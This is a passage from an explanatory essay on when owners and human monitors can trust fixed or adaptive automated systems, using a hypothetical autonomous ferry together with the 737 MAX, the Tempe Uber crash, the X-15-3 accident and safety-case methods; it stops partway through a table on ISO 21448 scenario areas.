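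Salako and Muhammad's main finding is that when a log records failures without their type, even assessors who try to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. On the ferry, such a log would not distinguish two needless stops, which are an annoyance, from two missed swimmers, which should end the trial.

### What a change does to the old evidence

Suppose the trial went well, and everyone accepts 1 in 1,000 as the ferry's failure rate. The owner then installs new software overnight. The engineers believe that it is as good as the old version, but they allow a 5 per cent chance that they have made it much worse, with one failure in 50 crossings. The chance of a failure on the next crossing is now

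0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195.

The expected failure rate has nearly doubled, although the engineers are 95 per cent sure that nothing has got worse. Slightly more than half of the risk comes from the 5 per cent chance that something has.

New crossings can reduce the doubt. The bad version would complete a crossing without failure with probability 0.98, and the good version with probability 0.999, so each clean crossing counts a little against the bad one. After n clean crossings, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the ferry has the bad version at

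0.05 × 0.98ⁿ / (0.05 × 0.98ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.999ⁿ).

| Clean crossings since the change | Time in service | Chance of the bad version | Expected failures per 1,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5% | 1.95 |
| 40 | 1 day | 2.4% | 1.45 |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 0.8% | 1.15 |
| 207 | just over 5 days | just under 0.1% | 1.02 |

A failure on the very first crossing would instead raise the chance of the bad version from 5 to 51 per cent.

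Revising this number becomes a trust mechanism if the owner uses it to decide what the ferry may do on its own. For instance, the monitor might dock by hand until the chance of the bad version falls below 0.1 per cent, and the owner might withdraw the ferry if that chance ever exceeds 20 per cent. No such revision was needed while everyone took the rate as settled and nobody changed the software.

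The figure of 207 depends on how often the bad version would fail. If the engineers feared one failure in 500 crossings instead of one in 50, the expected rate would rise only from 0.001 to 0.00105. But they would need almost 4,000 clean crossings, or 99 days, to bring the same doubt below 0.1 per cent. A clean week is therefore much stronger evidence against a disastrous update than against one that made the ferry slightly worse.

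Frequent changes can keep the doubt from going away. Suppose the owner installs new software every night, each update has a 5 per cent chance of turning a good version into the bad one, and no update repairs a bad one. The ferry never completes the 207 crossings on one version. The doubt settles into a daily cycle, falling from about 9.3 per cent each morning to 4.6 per cent each evening, however many months pass without a failure. Better checks before each update would reduce that 5 per cent chance and so lower both figures.

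### A changing strait around an unchanged ferry

The failure rate also depends on conditions in the strait, which the owner cannot keep fixed. Suppose the ferry fails once in 2,000 crossings in daylight and once in 200 after dark. In summer, 10 per cent of crossings are in the dark, and the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00095, just within a limit of 1 in 1,000. In winter, 45 per cent are in the dark, and the rate rises to 0.0025 even though the software has not changed. This increase is larger than the one in the software example.

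The 3/p rule therefore requires stable operating conditions as well as a fixed system. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), models with a constant event rate may suit "an unchanging vehicle that operates under statistically unchanging conditions". Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, warn against using data from summer alone to predict how a vehicle will behave in winter. They add that public roads are sure to change, if only because more automated vehicles will be using them.

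A defender of the claim can answer that only the mix of day and night has changed, and the ferry's rate for each is the same as before. An owner who knows both rates can work out the winter figure in advance and have the monitor steer after dark. This would be an ordinary permit condition that nobody would have to revise in response to the ferry's behavior. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of learned components, similarly uses separate failure probabilities for different situations.

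Testing each condition separately works for conditions that somebody thought to separate, though it takes longer. To show a rate below 1 in 200 after dark, the ferry needs about 600 clean crossings in the dark, which takes 150 days at the summer schedule of four a day. Separate testing does not help with a change nobody considered, such as a sailing school opening beside the pier. The daylight rate may then rise, and the first sign could be a near miss.

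When conditions change, assessors often either reuse old evidence in full or throw it away. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much of it could still count when an unaltered vehicle stays in the same city and winter turns to summer. They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs she can defend and then calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them.

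In the example, the assessor is 80 per cent sure, for each season separately, that the vehicle fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. She is also 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, based on figures showing that adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, she can be at least 84.4 per cent confident that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. If she also has 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the winter, her confidence rises to about 89.9 per cent.

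In this example, the 1,000 winter scenarios provided as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, so each counted for roughly an eighth of a summer scenario. More winter evidence adds less and less, because the assessor's stated beliefs limit how much it can contribute in total.

The example also uses evidence from a harder season to support sailing in an easier one. An owner with a clean summer record who wants to sail in winter could not honestly claim that the new conditions are no worse. Even when moving from winter to summer, the comparison depends on how complete the list of adverse scenarios is. Summer on the strait brings long evenings and calm water, but it also brings kayaks. An assessor who had considered only darkness, rain and traffic might be 90 per cent sure that summer is no worse, and be wrong because she had left out the kayaks.

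### Fixed rules that still surprise people

An automation surprise is an action by an automated system that its user did not expect. A common cause is a mode error, in which the user acts as if the system were in one mode when it is in another.

The ferry's lever could easily produce one. Suppose that in transit mode, a push on the lever gives the monitor the helm until she hands it back. In docking mode, a short push only nudges the ferry sideways, and the controller then returns to its path. The ferry normally enters docking mode 150 metres from the pier, but does so at 300 metres when a strong current is behind it. One afternoon, 250 metres out with a strong current behind the ferry, she sees a swimmer, gives the lever a short push and believes she has the helm. A few seconds later, the ferry turns back towards the swimmer. Every part has worked as designed, and all of these rules may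 be in the manual.

A monitor learns such rules slowly from experience. If the early switch happens on one crossing in 5,000, a monitor who had been aboard for all 3,600 crossings would still have a 49 per cent chance of never having seen it. The third premise, that she can learn how a fixed system behaves, is true only of behaviour she sees or somebody tells her about.

But what she learns when a fixed system surprises her, such as the early switch, stays true as long as the software stays the same. The owner can add it to the training, and the designers can show the current mode in large letters on the display. On a ferry that learns, the switching distance might be different next month, and she may not notice. A fixed system is easier to learn, but she may still learn about a behavior too late.

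The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time. On a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings. MCAS followed the same rule on both flights and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

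The rule in MCAS was fairly simple, although people sometimes blame accidents like these on automation too complex to understand. But Boeing's manual for pilots did not describe the rule before the first crash, and MCAS hardly ever acted in normal flight, so pilots had little chance to discover the rule themselves. Clear mode displays and better manuals would be a sensible response to both the lever and MCAS, but they depend on the designers realising which rules will matter.

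When regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash, they were in effect using a trust mechanism on a fixed system. A sound assessment would probably have caught the aircraft's dependence on a single sensor, but the regulators had believed their assessment was sound. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear accident as examples of how badly such assessments can go wrong, even after thorough and costly checks.

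Repairing the fault also changes the system, which brings back the doubt in the software example. Bishop and colleagues caution that, for machine learning and very complex conventional software, nobody can assume repairs will lower the failure rate, which may go up and down from one version to the next.

### Failure rates too low to test

So far the target has been one failure in 1,000 crossings. An owner might accept that rate for hard dockings, but at the same rate the ferry would run down a swimmer every 25 days on average. A target of one in a million would require three million clean crossings under the 3/p rule, which would take this ferry about 205 years.

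Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours. Testers with one copy could expect to wait more than a million years for one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. These figures assume a constant failure rate. If the rate varied over time, testers would need even more data, because they would have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest. A fixed system is therefore easier to test, but testing it to this standard would still take far too long.

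They also considered whether finding and repairing bugs could shorten the wait. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) gave requirements of this kind a name in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Bishop and colleagues explain that a requirement is "ultra-high" when a system could fall short of it and still pass any feasible test. Automated cars raise the same problem. Bishop and colleagues report a calculation by Kalra and Paddock (2016) that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to give 95 per cent confidence that they are at least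 as safe as the average American driver, who is involved in about one death per 100 million miles. A Bayesian assessor could manage with 69 million miles, but only if she were already 90 per cent sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target.

This is a serious problem for the first premise. At the failure rates that matter most, no one establishes the rate by testing before service, even for a system that never changes. The usual reply is that testing was never meant to be the only evidence. For design faults, Western civil aviation regulators ask for proof that the makers followed good development and checking practices, rather than for statistics. An airliner's record in service then adds to this evidence.

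That leaves the possibility that the evidence of good practice is misleading. The 2024 paper by Bishop and colleagues deals with it by the same sum as in the software example, applied to a system that nobody has changed. Suppose an authority is 99 per cent sure that an aircraft's chance of a catastrophic failure is at most one in a billion per flight, and sure that it is at most one in 1,000 if that claim is wrong. The bound on the risk of the next flight is then

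0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent. The makers could improve their claim from one in a billion to one in a trillion without making any noticeable difference to the result. Putting figures on the same idea in a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) supposed that nine in ten new airliner models meet a target of one accident in ten million flights while the tenth has one in 100. A passenger on a newly certified model who knows nothing else would face a risk of about one in 1,000. These are illustrations, not estimates of how often certification fails.

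The bound falls slowly as safe operation accumulates. An authority that starts out 80 per cent sure that the accident rate is at most one in 100,000 needs about 1,000 missions without an accident before it can believe in a rate of one in 10,000. A fixed system therefore enters service with the same kind of doubt that an update creates, and experience in service reduces the doubt in both cases.

In their 2022 paper, Bishop and colleagues asked how confident an owner can be that there will be no mishap over a limited future period, a narrower question than the lifetime failure rate. The assessor states the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault and makes the worst possible assumption about everything else. If she puts that probability at 92 per cent, a clean record of any length justifies 95 per cent confidence in five times as much further operation without a mishap. The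 ferry's 3,600 clean crossings would justify that confidence in another 18,000, or 450 days of service. If she starts at 82 per cent, they would justify it in only another 3,600.

The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to cause trouble soon. With these numbers, it would occur about once in 9,800 crossings. A ferry with such a fault has a 69 per cent chance of completing the first 3,600 crossings without the fault occurring, but only a 16 per cent chance of doing so over the next 18,000. Even so, the result depends mostly on the assessor's initial 92 per cent.

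If four identical ferries join the first on the same strait, the period also shrinks, because the five use up the 18,000 crossings in 90 days instead of 450. The owner would then have to extend the permission in stages, and only while the record stays clean. A single mishap caused by the design would end the permission, because it would show that the system has a fault. This procedure is a trust mechanism for a fixed system, needed because the owner could not prove enough in advance.

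Bishop and colleagues think it plausible that a very simple system has a substantial chance of being completely free of faults, but they do not expect this of complex driving software that relies on machine learning. On the ferry, an assessor might put the chance at 92 per cent for a small program that stops the engines when radar shows a fixed obstacle dead ahead, but not for the learned detector. The method also assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. If the owner can show that a change did no harm, the old record still counts, and relying on it can only make the estimate too pessimistic.

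### The claim that survives

A fixed system needs no trust mechanism if the evidence gathered before service was strong enough to support the required failure rate and the system operates under the conditions that evidence covered. The person monitoring it must also know in advance about any behaviour that would require her to step in. A slow crane in a closed factory might meet these requirements. A ferry with a learned detector on an open strait would not, even if its owner never updated the software.

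Owners have to revise their trust in both fixed and adaptive systems, but the revising can go on longer for adaptive ones. While a fixed system works in stable conditions, each run without a failure adds to the same record, and the owner's doubt can shrink until further revision makes little practical difference. Each change to an adaptive system makes part of its record less relevant. Unless someone can show that the change did no harm, the owner has to start reducing the doubt again, and must keep doing so for as long as changes come faster than evidence about them.

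## When does a monitor's trust stop matching the machine?

An owner can use Bayes' rule to revise an estimate of the ferry's failure rate, but the monitor on the bridge relies mostly on her impression of the machine. As a result, she can trust the machine too much (overtrust) or too little (undertrust, Lee and See's "distrust").

### What each error costs

Undertrust does harm whenever the machine is better at the job than the person who takes over, even though it can look like the safer mistake. Suppose the ferry docks hard once in 1,000 dockings in most winds, but once in 50 in a southerly, which blows during one docking in ten. When the monitor steers by hand, she docks hard once in 200, whatever the wind.

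| What the monitor does | Hard dockings per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Takes the helm only in a southerly (trust matches the ferry) | 14 |
| Never takes the helm (overtrust in a southerly) | 29 |
| Always takes the helm (undertrust in other winds) | 50 |

She could know the overall rates and still trust the ferry too much. The ferry averages 29 hard dockings in 10,000 and she averages 50, so if she compared only the averages, she would leave it in control even in a southerly. Her trust has to match the ferry's ability in each situation.

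Misplaced trust has effects beyond hard dockings. Undertrust has the benefit of keeping a monitor in practice, because they often dock by hand, while overtrust can lead to a death if the ferry fails to detect a swimmer. Overtrust is also harder to spot. An owner can see from the log that a monitor keeps taking the helm, but a monitor who trusts the ferry too much leaves the same log as one who trusts it the right amount, until the ferry fails.

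### Why rare failures defeat monitoring

Overtrust often develops during a long run without failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research on automation complacency, a drop in performance that occurs when a person doesn't monitor an automated system closely enough. Researchers have found it in industrial simulations, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so making a system more reliable can make the person monitoring it less effective.

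In one experiment that the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants do several jobs at once on a simple flight simulator while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine stayed equally reliable were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only job, participants detected failures well. A ferry monitor who also answers the radio and fills in forms is therefore at more risk of missing a failure than one who only watches.

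The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The monitor's skills fade without use, and they know less about the current state of the process than if they were controlling it. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job is harder than normal. On the ferry, the monitor may get no practice on calm days and then have to dock by hand in the worst gusts of the year.

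Experience does little to correct careless monitoring when failures are rare. Suppose the ferry makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 crossings, and the monitor can prevent an accident if she looks up within eight seconds of the error. If she looks up every 30 seconds, she catches only 27 per cent of the errors in time. Yet she has a 41 per cent chance of completing 1,200 crossings, a month's work, without an accident. If the ferry errs only once in 10,000 crossings, that chance rises to 92 per cent, and she has even less reason to think she should look up more often.

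A more reliable ferry can then have more accidents. If an alert monitor catches 95 per cent of the errors on the first ferry, an accident happens about once in 20,000 crossings. If the owner replaces it with the ferry that errs a tenth as often, and the monitor relaxes until she catches only 27 per cent of the errors, an accident happens about once in 13,600 crossings. She would have to catch half of the errors for the new ferry to be as safe as the old one.

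A NASA definition quoted by the NTSB describes complacency as a feeling of self-satisfaction, while one from Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) mentions only insufficient attention. The second definition is easier to apply because an investigator can measure where someone looked. But looking away doesn't show that an operator trusted the machine too much, since she may have been bored.

### The Tempe crash

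At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driving itself around an 11.2-mile test loop in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and one operator sat in the driver's seat.

The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. To predict where an object would go, the software used its class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and its earlier positions. But whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Its designers had also made no allowance for jaywalkers, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data and from video of the operator:

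| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser scanner, detects her as an unknown object, and the software predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The class alternates between vehicle and unknown object, and the predicted path between standing still and moving along the next lane |
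| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path. It is too late to steer around her, and a one-second delay in braking begins |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds, and the software starts a plan to slow down gradually |
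| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but she got no alert when it started. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision without exceeding either of two limits, a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a cap on how abruptly it braked. It could not, so it did not brake hard even to soften the impact. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit the pedestrian.

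Volvo's own emergency braking was inactive because Uber had it switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. In effect, Uber's engineers didn't trust the car's hazard detection enough to let the car brake at once, and relied on one person to compensate.

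Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her last look lasted five seconds, during which the car travelled nearly 100 metres. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

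The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible, though nobody measured her trust in the car, and some people would watch television at work whatever they thought of the software. She had already completed the loop 73 times with the car driving itself. Even if all those trips went perfectly, the 3/p rule would show only that the car failed dangerously less than about once in 24 loops. Earlier that evening, she had taken the wheel three seconds after an alert that the driving system was disengaging. She may have come to expect a warning whenever the car had a problem, but the software could not warn her of an error it had not detected.

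Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot above the brake, watch the road, and record unusual events on a tablet. Until autumn 2017, a second employee in the passenger seat had done the recording. Uber then combined the two jobs, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video, usually only after someone reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks still identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's video before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

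The NTSB judged that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Uber also stopped delaying emergency braking. These changes would help even if an operator still trusted the car too much, though a camera can't detect whether an operator who is looking at the road understands what she sees.

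### Judging whether an update has helped

The problems in Tempe did not depend on the software changing during the drive. When a machine does change, its monitor has to notice the change and work out whether it is an improvement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people do this with a program that moves around a grid. The program gained points for collecting blue and green balls, and lost points for red balls, lava and each step.

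The researchers recruited 308 people online and analysed data from 280 of them. Each participant watched the program and corrected moves they disagreed with. The researchers' system then switched to whichever policy, or rule for choosing moves, best matched those corrections, selecting from a small set trained in advance. Each participant went through this process five times.

The 69 people in the control group received a notice of each update, which the system installed automatically. Everyone else watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them, knowing that an update could make things worse. Of these people, 62 saw the policies on the board where they had just made corrections, 76 on a randomly chosen board, and 73 on a board where the two policies' scores differed most.

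The researchers judged each update by the average score over 18 boards. When an update made the program worse, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected chose correctly only 42.0 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The familiar board probably misled them because the system had chosen the new policy to match their corrections on it. In the control group, 74 per cent of updates improved the program's score on the corrected board, but only 65 per cent improved its average over the 18 boards.

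Participants still gave the familiar board higher ratings for helping them see how their feedback had changed the program. When an update was an improvement, people who saw the familiar board were also better at judging the narrower question of whether the program now did better on that board (89.8 against 77.7 per cent).

Suppose the ferry's monitor complains about a bad docking in a westerly wind, and the owner shows her the new software docking well in the same wind. The demonstration may please her but teach her nothing about southerlies. Showing her the conditions in which the old and new software differ most would be more useful. Solomon and colleagues could find such conditions because they had a scoring rule and could run both policies on many boards. An owner can do something similar in a simulator, but only for conditions somebody has thought to simulate.

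The evidence on whether a bad update lowers people's trust is weaker. Solomon and colleagues say earlier research shows that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse, but they give no figures. Their own study measured trust only at the end, when each participant chose whether to play a round for a bonus or let the program play it. People who had seen the largest differences chose the program most often, though only the comparison with the random-board group was statistically significant. In that group alone, those who let the program play had better programs than those who played themselves, as one would expect if their trust was well calibrated.

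The participants were not professionals, and their bonus was at most £1. The changes they judged were based on their own corrections, which may have made them more likely to assume an improvement. A monitor who arrives to find new software on the ferry may be more suspicious of it.

### When beliefs stay put

A monitor can also see clear evidence about a machine without changing her opinion of it. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The experiment had 7,200 trials, ten per person for each task. In each trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, and found out whether it was correct. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

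The researchers compared these ratings with a Bayesian benchmark. Suppose a person starts with a belief p₀ that the AI will be correct, and gives that belief the weight of S earlier observations. After c correct and f incorrect answers, her belief should be

(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f).

If she starts at 0.80 with S = 10, one incorrect answer should lower her belief to 8/11, or about 0.73.

On average, people's ratings moved about half as far as the benchmark (a slope of 0.494), mostly because 67.3 per cent of the ratings did not move at all. Among those that did, the slope was 0.949, close to a full adjustment. In the ferry example's trust equation, every crossing shifts trust slightly, so the equation might fit a monitor's ratings over a month and still be wrong about most individual crossings.

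People who never changed their rating in 30 trials finished with an average error of 29.5 percentage points relative to the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 for everyone else. Having an accurate rating already therefore doesn't seem to explain why this group left theirs alone. The feedback they received had also contradicted their beliefs about as much as it had other people's.

Biswas and colleagues point out that a person's rating can stay the same even when her belief has changed, because she may become slightly more doubtful and not bother to move the slider. They distinguish this case, and the case where her belief hasn't changed, from a third, in which she changes her mind about the AI but goes on using it as before. Their analysis did not establish how often this happens. The distinction matters to a ferry's owner because the remedies differ. A summary of recent dockings might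 help a monitor who hasn't noticed that the ferry is getting worse. A monitor who already doubts the ferry but still leaves it in control may need a clear rule about when to take the helm.

### The loss of X-15-3

The people in these experiments saw whether the machine had succeeded, but an adaptive controller can compensate for a fault so well that its monitor sees nothing unusual. Such masking may have contributed to the loss of one of NASA's three X-15s, rocket-powered research aircraft that made nearly 200 successful flights between 1959 and 1968.

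A controller's gain determines how strongly it responds to an error. Too low a gain makes the aircraft sluggish, and too high a gain makes it oscillate. The best value varies with speed and air density, both of which changed greatly during an X-15 flight. Two of the three X-15s had fixed gains. The third, X-15-3, had a Honeywell controller called the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains in flight.

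Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a conference paper from 2008, explain how it worked. The MH-96 filtered its own output to isolate oscillations at around 0.5 hertz, or one cycle every two seconds, where signs of instability were likely to appear. It then compared their size with a fixed threshold:

y = |filtered output| − threshold.

The control system lowered the gains when the oscillations were too large and raised them otherwise. This kept the gains as high as possible without making the aircraft unstable. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, and the difference was clearest during re-entry.

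The same design could hide faults. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that pilots generally did not notice when a component failed, because backup components and changes in gain made up for it.

An adaptive controller could hide a fault on a ferry in the same way. Suppose the ferry normally needs 7 degrees of rudder, out of a maximum of 35, to dock in a crosswind. As a fault gradually weakens the rudder's effect, the controller turns it further to compensate. It needs 14 degrees when the rudder is half as effective, and 28 when it is a quarter as effective. The monitor's trust stays high because she sees the same smooth dockings. Once the rudder is down to a fifth of its normal effect, docking takes all 35 degrees, and the controller can't turn the rudder any further to counter a gust. She could have seen the problem coming on a display of the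 rudder angle.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams was flying X-15-3 when an electrical disturbance slightly degraded its controls at 85,000 feet. He switched to backup systems and continued to climb. During a planned manoeuvre, the aircraft's wings rocked too far and its nose began to drift off course. At its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, it was pointing 15 degrees to the right. The drift continued as it descended, and the aircraft went into a spin at five times the speed of sound.

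Adams got out of the spin, but the aircraft was then diving upside down. About seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that prevented any further recovery. The aircraft broke apart 17 seconds after the oscillation began, killing Adams.

Adams had little direct evidence of how much control he had left, because the MH-96 was designed to make the aircraft respond the same way in all conditions. People on the ground could not see the problem either. Less than 40 seconds before Adams reported the spin, a controller told him that he was a little high but in good shape. The control room apparently had no heading indicator, since Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* recounts that the accident board recommended installing one. NASA later added a control room display that showed the aircraft's attitude, heading and sideslip in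 real time. The article also suggests that Adams may have played down the severity of his vertigo.

To investigate the controller's part in the accident, Dydek and colleagues built a computer model of the aircraft and the MH-96. In normal conditions, the simulated aircraft followed its planned path closely. They then represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the two control surfaces on the wings. The simulated aircraft's heading drifted, paused at around 15 degrees and drifted again, after which the aircraft fell into a spin and the controller began to oscillate. The fault had changed the aircraft's behaviour so much that the MH-96 could not adjust its gains well enough to compensate. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) add in a longer article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, that the oscillation kept the controller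 from lowering its pitch gain, its normal way of restoring stability.

The simulation shows that a fault like this could have led to the crash, but not that it did. In the simulation, the wing-rocking was not excessive and the aircraft never came out of its spin. A simple control program replaced the pilot, and it could not carry out the recovery techniques that Adams probably used. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), which is based on reconstructed flight data, puts more weight on the pilot's situation. It argues that electrical, control and instrument failures affected his decisions as well as the aircraft, and that oversights in the design of his displays and controls contributed to the accident. The two accounts are compatible. The controller's oscillation came after the spin, so it cannot explain why Adams first lost control, but it may explain why he could not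 save the aircraft.

Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern adaptive controller and tested it with the same simulated fault. It kept the aircraft stable and completed the flight. It measures more of the aircraft's motion, accounts for how far the control surfaces can move, and adds its adjustments to those of a conventional controller. Dydek and colleagues call it "provably correct" and claim that such a controller would have made all of the X-15's flights safe.

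Their evidence does not support such a broad claim. They designed the new controller specifically to handle a loss of control effectiveness, then tested it on that kind of fault. The mathematical proof also covers only the kinds of fault and uncertainty described in its assumptions. The accident record contains too few cases to settle the matter. NASA's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* describes the loss of X-15-3 as the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

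## Can testing and argument before use cover what nobody anticipated?

Dydek and colleagues could prove how their controller would respond to the faults they had described, but not to any others. An authority deciding whether a ferry may carry passengers has the same problem, because it cannot describe everything that might happen on the strait. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue that testing alone cannot solve this problem, because there are too many combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions to test even a representative sample. They recommend building a persuasive argument that uses all the available information as evidence. The US military already does this for systems that contain explosives. It fields them after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below about one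 in a million, a rate too low to confirm by testing.

### An assurance case for the ferry

Hodge and colleagues describe the assurance case, or safety case, as the most widely used approach for safety-critical systems that contain machine learning. A case for the ferry might begin like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The ferry is safe enough to cross by itself with one monitor aboard |
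| Context | This strait, by day and night, in winds of up to 12 metres a second and visibility of at least 500 metres |
| Argument | The engineers have identified the hazardous scenarios that can arise in this context, and the ferry deals acceptably with each of them |
| Evidence | Records of how the engineers drew up the list, simulator results, tests of the detector and the log of 200 trial crossings |

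The engineers then split the argument into smaller claims until each one rests directly on evidence. For example, the ferry avoids swimmers if the detector finds them at 60 metres, the planner responds to every detection, and the propellers stop the ferry in time. Test images support the claim about the detector, and sea trials support the claim about the propellers.

Osborne and Hawkins point out in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that engineers can show any system, autonomous or not, to be safe only in a defined context. With a conventional ship, they trust the crew to deal with the unexpected. If they cannot count on a person to step in, they need more confidence before the ship sails that they have understood every hazardous scenario.

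The argument for the ferry therefore depends on how complete the list of scenarios is. Researchers at the University of York have published a method for drawing one up. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe a hazardous scenario by what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. At each decision, analysts compare what is really there with what the system believes is there. For the ferry's approach to the pier, part of the analysis might look like this:

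| Swimmer ahead? | Ferry believes there is one? | If it carries on | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Collision | Safe |
| Yes | No | Collision | Safe, but only by luck |
| No | Yes | Safe | A needless stop, perhaps in another ship's path |

The analysts can include the possibility that the detector misses a swimmer without knowing why it would. This covers causes nobody has thought of, such as an unusual bathing cap, but only if somebody has listed swimmers among the things the detector might miss.

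The level of detail matters too. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose designers listed "walls" but not what the walls were made of, and so would overlook translucent walls, which some sensors cannot detect. But adding detail soon makes the analysis unmanageable. If the ferry's engineers list ten features of the strait, each with four possible settings, there are just over a million combinations (4¹⁰). At 40 crossings a day, trying each one once would take about 72 years.

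A few dozen well-chosen tests could include every pair of settings. They might well have exposed the ferry that lurched among the dinghies, because that behaviour needed only many dinghies and a late ferry. But the engineers would have had to list lateness as a feature, and few people would think to include the timetable when describing a strait. Testing pairs also misses any failure that needs three conditions at once. Sparrow and colleagues warn that autonomous systems respond in ways too complex and nonlinear for traditional methods of designing experiments to guarantee adequate coverage.

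Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in a complex, open environment such as a city street. If analysts miss a hazardous scenario within the system's domain, nobody assesses it or takes measures against it.

### Shrinking the unknown hazardous area

Car makers have a standard for dealing with such omissions. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a vehicle's specification or performance is inadequate. ISO 26262 covers component faults. The first edition of ISO 21448, from June 2022, is still current, but ISO is revising it and began studying a working draft in July 2026. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) explains that a companion document, PAS 8800, covers managing the safety of AI in road vehicles.

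ISO 21448 would not apply to a ferry, but its division of scenarios into four areas works equally well at sea:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
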